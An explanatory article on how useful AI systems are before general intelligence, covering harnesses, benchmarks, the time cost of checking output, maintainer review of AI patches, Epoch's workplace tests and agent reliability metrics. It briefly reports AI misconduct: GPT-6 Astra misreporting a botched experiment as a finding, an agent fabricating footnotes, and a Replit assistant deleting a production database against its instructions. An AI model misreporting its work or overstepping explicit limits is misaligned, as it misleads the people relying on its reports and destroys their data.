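# How useful AI systems are before general intelligence, and what product design adds

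## What makes an AI system useful to the person using it

The usefulness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the value a user gets from it after subtracting its price and the time the user spends instructing it, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Most discussion of AI in the 2020s concerns large language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Their capability has grown fast, but it is harder to establish how much their usefulness has grown, because usefulness also depends on the task, the software around the model and how serious a mistake would be.

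An AI system can do much of an office task well and still not produce work its user can accept. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried leading models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to an employee's work, but that Epoch would still have rejected or revised all of the work they produced. One model can now usually make an acceptable basic chart, a simpler job, in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that job.

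### Model, scaffold and product

An AI system's *model* is its trained network. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, a model on its own takes in text, produces text, keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer. If a person has a folder of forty PDF receipts and needs a spreadsheet for an expense claim, they can paste in the text of one receipt and the model can return the date, vendor and amount. The model cannot open the folder or save a file, and can only produce a request, in a fixed format, for another program to do so.

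The *scaffold*, which many writers call a harness, is that other program. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out the model's requests, returns the results and decides when to stop. The receipts job then becomes a loop: read a file, extract the amount, write a row and go on to the next file. At the end, the model might compare the total with the sum of the rows. A model that acts over many steps in this way is an *agent*. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and context a model works from and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but the difference matters mainly to people who train models.

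The *product* is what the user opens and pays for. It combines a model and a scaffold with an interface, permissions and default settings. One example is Claude Cowork, a desktop application that the AI company Anthropic released in January 2026. Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing illustrates what it does with a task almost identical to the receipts job. The user describes the outcome, and the application plans the steps and carries them out on the user's own files, inside an isolated virtual machine that blocks network connections by default. The isolation makes it more reasonable to give the model access to the folder, although it doesn't improve the model's ability to read a receipt.

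How much the scaffold, or harness, adds varies a good deal. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% with a different adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). By contrast, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models with three widely used coding harnesses. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Plausibly, a poorly fitting harness can waste much of a model's ability, while the choice among mature ones usually matters less. There are exceptions, such as a harness that trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

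Users generally get changes to the model and the harness at the same time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model and an updated harness together complete web tasks 1.9 times faster than their predecessors. We can't tell from that figure alone how much of the speedup came from each.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, which a grader scores. For an agent, the grader should usually score the outcome, meaning the state of the world at the end of the trial. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, and Anthropic notes that any such test covers both together.

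Evaluations of AI agents usually highlight the average success rate across all tasks, but a high average doesn't by itself mean that an agent benefits its user. The same agent might succeed on 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another, and the user has one particular task to do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average also doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. The score also leaves out the time the user spends writing instructions and reading the output. If an agent gets nine out of ten expense claims right, the user still has to check all ten to find the wrong one.

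### Usefulness and general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, though definitions differ, as do views on whether it marks a threshold at all. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On September 3, 2026, the company said that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). EconoTimes considered it an open question whether Astra meets the economic part of OpenAI's definition, and noted that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work.

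Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the whole range of work it can do compared with people, so the label does little to settle how useful it is to one user for one job, overheads included. A narrow system can save someone with receipts to process most of an hour, while a very general one saves no time if the user cannot give it the files or has to check every line afterwards.

### When assistance saves time

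A small calculation makes the overheads explicit. Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand. Instructing the AI takes *c* minutes and checking its work takes *r*. The AI succeeds with probability *p*; when it fails, the user notices and does the whole task by hand. The user always spends *c* and *r*, and spends *H* as well in a fraction 1 − *p* of cases, so the expected time with AI is

*c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

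That is less than *H* only when

*p* > (*c* + *r*)/*H*.

If the expense claim takes an hour by hand, five minutes to explain to the AI and ten minutes to check against the receipts, the threshold is 15/60, or 25%. At a success rate of 90%, the expected time is 5 + 10 + 6 = 21 minutes instead of 60. At 10% it is 69 minutes, which is longer than doing the claim by hand. Even a perfect AI leaves 15 minutes of explaining and checking, so it can make the job at most four times faster. Close to that limit, the checking time can matter more than the success rate. Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% saves three minutes, while a layout that lets the user check in five minutes instead of ten saves five.

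Some users would try again instead of doing the work themselves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, assumes that the worker prompts and verifies until the AI succeeds, which in the notation above takes (*c* + *r*)/*p* minutes on average. The threshold is still 25%, but the user saves more time above it and loses more below it. At 90% success the claim takes about 17 minutes, and at 10% it takes 150. These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

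*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation with figures from real work. Its benchmark draws tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. On a subset of 220 tasks, the work took professionals an average of 404 minutes, by their own validated estimates, and reviewing an AI's version took 109. The formula includes the model's running time, a few minutes, but no time for writing instructions. Using the AI therefore saves time only if its success rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, whose work beat the professional's 12.5% of the time, made the job slower, at 0.87 times the unaided speed. The speed was 1.02 times with o4-mini, which had a success rate of 29.1%, and 1.12 times with GPT-5, at 39.0%. Counting only GPT-5's running time would give a speedup of 90 times, and review and rework account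 for the whole difference.

The 1.12 figure is probably too low, because it is calculated as if the expert starts over whenever the AI's version loses. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varies the time added by a failed draft from zero to a full redo, and estimates that GPT-5 speeds up the work by 1.12 to 3.56 times. Success rates have also risen since. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. If ties count as successes and review still takes 109 minutes, the formula gives about 170 minutes, a speed-up of 2.4 times. The maximum is 3.7 times, for a model that never fails and runs instantly.

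Estimates of the time AI saves depend on how long review takes. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* estimates a saving of three hours on a seven-hour task, with a 72% success rate and an hour of evaluation. The formula gives about four hours, before subtracting time for writing instructions. With the 109 minutes of review that Patwardhan and colleagues measured, it gives a little over three.

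### Working without a check

Everything so far has a person reading the output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* calls such a step augmented, and calls a step automated when the AI executes it end to end and no human verifies the result. Automation saves *r* minutes every time, but mistakes now reach whoever uses the work. Suppose an undetected error costs *D* minutes to put right: a wrong total goes to the finance department, someone pays it, and a month later several people have to unwind the payment. The expected time, including theirs, is *c* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Skipping the check beats checking only when

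1 − *p* < *r*/(*D* − *H*).

With *D* at 600 minutes, the right-hand side is 10/540, or 1.85%. The AI has to succeed more than about 98% of the time.

| Success rate | Expected minutes, with a check | Expected minutes, no check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 455 |
| 50% | 45 | 305 |
| 90% | 21 | 65 |
| 95% | 18 | 35 |
| 98% | 16.2 | 17 |
| 99% | 15.6 | 11 |

At a 90% success rate, the same system cuts the job by two-thirds when its user checks the result, but is worse than no AI when nobody does. Because assistance is useful at modest success rates that are too low for unattended work, a system can be useful for years before it is reliable enough to work unchecked. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reports a related result, that delegating without verification can lower the chance that the task is done correctly if the AI is less reliable than the worker.

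A middle option is for the AI to work through several steps and a person to check only the last. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* treats this as a trade-off. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time, but the user checks once instead of five times. That can be worthwhile if one look at the finished spreadsheet is enough to tell whether the whole chain worked.

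Measuring how long a task takes misses the later consequences of skipping a check. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6 minutes without checking it. The second analyst has saved 28 more minutes only if the two wrong figures never matter. Lijo proposes reporting how much time an error would have to waste before the tool was no longer worth using. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error wastes less than 600 minutes on average.

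Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer instead of a person. The drafts contained an error 30% of the time, but he told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. By that measure, the skipped checks saved 21 minutes per draft but led to errors that added 135 minutes.

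The 25% threshold rests partly on the assumption that checking catches every error. Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time but never reaches zero. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a ten-minute check catches about 86% of errors. With a 600-minute penalty for each one missed, the expense claim at 90% success takes 28 minutes on average instead of 21, still well under an hour. But the break-even success rate rises from 25% to about 66%. For most tasks it probably lies between the two, since many failures are obvious at a glance. The required success rate is "modest" only when errors are easy to spot or do little harm if missed.

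The other assumption is that a failure only means doing the task over. This is often too pessimistic for a draft that nobody has used yet. When experts graded the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's, they most often rated them acceptable but subpar. But they rated roughly 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of such mistakes out of their savings estimate. An agent with access to files and accounts can also do damage before anyone checks its output.

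The user also doesn't know *p* at the start. By Lijo's rule of thumb, to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some limit, a user has to check a number of outputs equal to about three divided by that limit and find no errors. For the expense claims, the user would have to check about 160 in a row without finding an error before having good grounds to stop checking.

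## When a high test score means acceptable work

The success rate *p* in these calculations is the chance that the user would accept the work unchanged. Benchmark scores usually measure something narrower, because benchmarks have to run quickly and often, which favours tasks with clear answers that a program can grade. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho compares this to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. Human graders don't fully solve the problem. By early 2026 models had matched professionals on GDPval, which human experts grade, but Ho still saw only muted economic effects. He attributes this to benchmark tasks being tidier than real work, although slow adoption could also explain it.

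A client, employer or editor applies an *acceptance standard*, the quality at which they would take the work without redoing it. This standard includes things that nobody has written into a test, such as whether a chart is easy to read or whether a colleague could maintain the code. Software is a good place to measure the difference between passing a test and meeting this standard, because the same code can go through an automatic test and then to a person who can reject it.

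### What maintainers would merge

Contributors to an open-source software project submit proposed changes as *pull requests*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge each one into the project or ask for revisions. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes 500 real issues from twelve such projects. The model writes a patch for each issue, but no maintainer reviews it. The patch counts as a success if the code then passes tests from the people who originally fixed the issue.

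In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which generates documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where such reviews normally happen, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. It had also removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

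METR included the 31 failed patches to check whether the benchmark ever rejects good work. Maintainers would have accepted a failed patch on only one of the 27 issues involved, so METR counts any patch that fails the tests as one the maintainers would also reject.

Maintainers are not always consistent, and some of their objections are matters of taste. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR divides each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

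After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. Even allowing for their own inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

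The size of the gap is less certain than its decimal place suggests. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by those two extremes instead gives a gap of about 18 or 30 points. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AI. The human patches were the final versions that the projects had merged, often after rounds of comments, and the reviewers may have recognised a few. Both would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. But these problems are too small to explain the whole gap, which appears in all three projects.

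Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, meaning the patch was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The more serious reasons were that the patch broke other code or that it passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. So the tests missed some plain bugs as well as bad style.

The reasons also show differences between models that the test scores don't show. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues in the sample, up from 51 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Much of the progress was from code that failed the tests to code that worked but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61, almost the same as the two newer Claude models, but its code quality, which mattered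 most to the maintainers, was substantially worse.

The benchmark will become more misleading over time if merge rates also rise more slowly than test scores. METR estimates that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the sample includes only models that were the best available at their release. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

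METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises after reading the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the complaints about quality. The models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, and all ran in a single scaffold. The finding that about half of passing patches were unacceptable therefore describes an earlier generation of agents working without feedback, on issues where the human fix changed about 17 lines on average. Current models may well do much better, but the benchmark's tests still check only how the code behaves, so a higher score is not direct evidence of better-written code.

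### Larger changes and stricter standards

METR's *Research Update*, from seven months earlier in August 2025, found a starker gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions in full and judged that none was ready to merge.

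Only four of those 15 passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects require. Three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests missed. Most of these faults are easy to fix individually, but an acceptable pull request can't have any of them, and each of the 15 had at least three.

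None out of four is compatible with the later study, in which maintainers would have merged half. With four cases, a true acceptance rate as high as about 50% could still produce no successes by chance. The work was also harder, since the human versions of these changes averaged more than 500 lines and METR didn't excuse missing tests, which were enough on their own to disqualify all four.

Standards also vary a lot between users. Both projects are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so they need thorough documentation and consistent formatting. METR notes that agents may do better where these matter less. A researcher who needs a script to run once might use code that stdlib-js maintainers would reject. Even for one kind of task, how often a model's work is acceptable therefore depends on who is accepting it and what they will do with it.

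METR also suggests why test scores might improve sooner than the acceptability of the work. AI companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, which could improve the checkable parts of a task first. Other parts, such as documentation and style, may catch up if AI judges can learn to give useful rewards for them. METR did see the agent make decent but incomplete progress on those parts.

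### Epoch's tests on its own work

Much office work has no automatic test, and the only way to grade it is to ask whether the person who needs it would use it. Ho graded AI systems this way in February 2026 on three tasks from his own job. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface for a complex economic model, and the site worked, but its predictions were often far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied the main text of an article into Epoch's newsletter but made up the footnotes. The third task was to write an article from data Ho supplied, and he didn't want to use that result either.

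Epoch then built a larger set of tests, the Epoch Automation Reports, and published the first results in October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

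Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with the average of 65% mentioned earlier. That figure is the share of criteria met on Epoch's rubric, not the share of the job done, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Work can meet most of the criteria on a rubric and still be unusable. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how many tokens, or small pieces of text, each model could use, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again. Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. It might lose only a few rubric items for this, but the mistake makes the experiment's main conclusion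 wrong, and a colleague reading only the write-up might not notice.

The failures in graphic design were easier to see. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model still produced a cluttered graph with too much information to get a point across. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Even a fully accurate graph can be too cluttered, and clutter is hard to test for automatically.

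The leading models generally did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. Models whose weights anyone can download struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. The rise is compatible with real gains on individual criteria, but it didn't change Epoch's overall verdict.

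Two writers who use these models heavily describe something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and still works mostly with an older model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer, but still finds parts of many tasks where it does much worse than people. He writes that these gaps no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to write tests for. These are personal impressions, but they come from people deciding which model to use for their own work.

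Epoch's results probably somewhat understate how useful current models are. Epoch had removed the basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the models' failure at all the remaining tasks is partly a result of that selection. The number of original tasks removed would be a better measure of progress. Epoch is also a single small employer with demanding standards, and 11 tasks are a small sample even of its own work.

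### What changes when work becomes acceptable

Hong and colleagues use these results to explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its scores. Until a model reaches the acceptance standard, a person has to evaluate its output and fix each mistake. Once it does, people can hand the task over. The researchers therefore expect much more economic impact as models reach the standard on more tasks. On this view, an improvement from 65% to 75% of the criteria has little effect compared with gaining the last few points.

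Acceptable work is likely to stay rare until scores are high and then become common quickly, because it has to meet every important requirement at once. Suppose a pull request has five requirements and an agent meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then 33% of its pull requests will meet all five. If the agent improves to 95% on each requirement, its average score rises by 15 points, but its share of acceptable pull requests more than doubles, to 77%. Real failures tend to cluster in the same submissions, which makes the rise less steep, but the share of acceptable work would still usually grow faster than the average score in this range.

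The claim that work below the standard is worth little is the weaker part of the argument. METR's 2025 review included rough estimates of how long a person would need to repair each submission. The four that passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, while the original maintainers had spent an average of 78 minutes per issue across the whole set. None of the four was acceptable, but a developer who started from one could have saved time if writing the instructions and reading the code took less than 52 minutes. The average repair time for all submissions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed the tests and still leaves half an hour for the instructions and reading.

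The formula in the previous section can take this into account. If a user who rejects the AI's work can repair it in *F* minutes, instead of spending *H* minutes doing the task by hand, the expected time becomes

*c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *c* and *r* are still the minutes spent on instructions and checking. With *H* at 78 and *F* at 26, and 20 minutes for instructions and checking together, the job takes 46 minutes even if *p* is zero. An agent that never produces acceptable work would then still save its user about 40% of the time.

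That is a best case, and the savings could easily disappear in practice. METR's staff estimated the repair times by comparing each submission with the finished human version, which a developer working on an open issue doesn't have. The two projects had also taken part in a METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

The March study also indicates how much unaccepted work is nearly good enough. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch and rated its progress towards being mergeable. Combining the ratings with the merge decisions shows roughly how every hundred attempts turned out. This estimate assumes that every patch a maintainer would merge was also rated above 80%, and it isn't adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency.

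| Outcome | Attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 44 |
| Passed the tests, but 80% of the way to mergeable or less | 24 |
| Rejected, but more than 80% of the way | 11 |
| Maintainer would merge | 21 |

About 11% of attempts were near misses, which a developer might have finished with modest effort. More than twice as many passed the tests but needed more work than that. Counting only merged patches therefore understates how much the agents helped, but counting every patch that passed the tests overstates it by more.

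Partial work can also be worth nothing. Ho, for example, gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds of feedback on the article it wrote for him. The model fixed some problems and introduced others. The final draft was readable, but it had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. This is also some evidence that feedback alone would not close the gap METR measured, though it is only one article, and several newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.5.

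A flawed draft seems more likely to help when its faults are easy to find and isolate. In the four submissions from METR's 2025 sample that passed the tests, the common faults were missing tests, thin documentation and bad formatting, which a developer can usually correct without rewriting the rest. The 11 that failed the tests all had faults in their core function too, and METR's estimates imply that they needed almost twice as long to repair. Ho's draft had inaccuracies and awkward sentences throughout, so repairing it meant going over every line. Astra's experiment was in between, because someone who spotted the token limit could change one number and keep the code, but would have to rerun the experiment and rewrite its conclusions.

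Crossing the acceptance standard is therefore worth most when the drafts just below it are of little use, and less when they are easy to repair. The quickest repair in METR's 2025 sample would have taken 15 minutes, so making that submission acceptable would have saved its user only that much time, and someone would still have had to read it before merging. The gain is larger when nobody has to read the work, but that requires more than producing acceptable work most of the time. Fable 5.1 is at about that level on Epoch's chart-making task. Someone still has to catch the charts it gets wrong, which is presumably why Epoch has only partly automated the task.

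## Reliability: succeeding every time and failing predictably

How much checking Epoch's charts need depends on how many go wrong and whether the staff can predict which ones. If the model failed only at maps, the staff could draw the maps themselves and stop checking the other charts. If any chart might be wrong, someone has to check them all. This predictability is part of *reliability*, which also covers how consistently and robustly a system performs and how bad its failures are.

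### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their attempts. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues have a measure, *outcome consistency*, that separates the two. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and average

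(2*p* − 1)²

over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half of the runs succeed. For agent A, *p* is always 1 or 0, and both values give a score of 1. For agent B it is always 0.8, which gives 0.6², or 0.36.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in five runs of a random task | 80% | 33% |
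| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

After a few weeks with agent A, a user knows which tasks to keep for themselves. Agent B might fail any task, so experience with it doesn't show which ones to keep. But B is the better choice when failures are obvious and retrying is easy. A programmer with a good automatic test can rerun B until the code passes, nearly always within five attempts, while A fails the same 20 tasks every time. Retrying doesn't help if nobody notices the failure, or if the agent has already refunded a customer during the failed attempt.

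Two leading coding models show a milder version of this contrast. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks, running each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, counting partial credit, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. A developer who can recognise a good patch and discard the rest might therefore prefer Opus, while one who will use whatever patch the model returns might prefer Astra.

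The gap can be much wider across a larger set of models. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that involve calling web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once in five runs, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The leading models scored only 2 to 4 points lower on this stricter measure than on average success, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 26 points lower.

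### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues base their framework on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. Its four dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define safety narrowly, as how often and how badly an agent does damage when it fails.

To measure consistency, the researchers compare outcomes as well as the types of action an agent takes from run to run, the order of those actions, and what each run costs. An agent that takes a different route each time is harder to audit, and one that sometimes uses 50 times more computation on the same request is hard to budget for. But low consistency isn't always a fault, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency and be of little use.

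Robustness is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its usual success rate, capped at 1. The changes are ones that shouldn't matter to a competent worker, such as a tool timing out, a database switching date formats, or a user typing a hurried fragment instead of a full sentence. If rephrasing the instructions lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, the agent's robustness to rephrasing is 0.75.

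To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the success rate, so that an agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. An agent can have one without the other. If it reports 80% every time and succeeds 80% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell from its reports which outputs to check. The predictability score combines both properties in the *Brier score*, which the researchers define as 1 minus the average of

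(*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 80% scores 0.84. One with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.98, and its user could safely skip many of the checks.

The last dimension captures the difference between misplacing a file and deleting it. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as

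1 − (chance of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does),

with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This is a standard way to express risk, but it can make rare disasters look small: an agent that deleted a company's database on 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99. For that reason the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions, and treat any decline in safety separately. The danger is real. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database even though its instructions forbade it.

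### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

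Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set to the minimum where the provider allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with paraphrased instructions (including typos and abbreviations), altered data formats, and faults in 20% of tool calls. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents became noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration). Their ability to tell which answers were wrong (discrimination) improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and worsened for some recent models. Consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds were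 still the most common violation.

Rewording the instructions still lowered the success rate of some models substantially, while technical faults rarely did. The faults may have had little effect partly because the test was easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a higher chance of success each time, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent had to handle.

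Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. In late November 2026, its newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it did not yet cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because the metrics reward consistency even when an agent consistently fails. The least accurate agent, for example, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others.

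Outcome consistency looks somewhat better in these combined scores than in the researchers' summary. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, and the next ten score between 0.55 and 0.73. The confidence scores look worse. The three most accurate agents succeed on 79% to 80% of tasks and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. An agent with that success rate could have done better, scoring about 0.84, by reporting 80% confidence on every task, if it had known its average success rate in advance.

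The gains in calibration may not extend to other kinds of work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. Five OpenAI models in the same scaffold succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%. They were less confident when they had encountered more error messages, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether they succeeded. None of the five was clearly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. In this small sample, though, the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

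The main experiment has other limits. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, and a different one might have changed the results. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each task is worth almost 4 percentage points. With only five runs per task, an agent also looks more consistent than it is, because the results can agree by luck. On average, agent B would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.2 instead of zero. An earlier version of the paper understated consistency, because an error in the formula gave zero to every task whose five runs didn't all agree. The team corrected this in the final version. The team also blocked several ways agents could have found GAIA's answers, including copies online.

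### How errors add up over a long task

Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it can't recover from them, it has a 59% chance of completing the five-step job mentioned earlier and a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of completing a seven-step job. Even at 99% per step, the chance falls below half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

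*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, once a model is accurate at single steps, a slight gain in that accuracy greatly extends the length of task it can finish. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length at which the model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to about 690. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

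Real agents don't follow this formula closely. On APIFlow-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of individual tasks, so by the formula it should complete about 35% of 20-task chains. It completed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. They grade a chain only on its final result and the earlier steps that result depends on, so some mistakes don't count. An agent that succeeds at the early steps of a chain also tends to succeed at the later ones, so failures cluster in the same runs.

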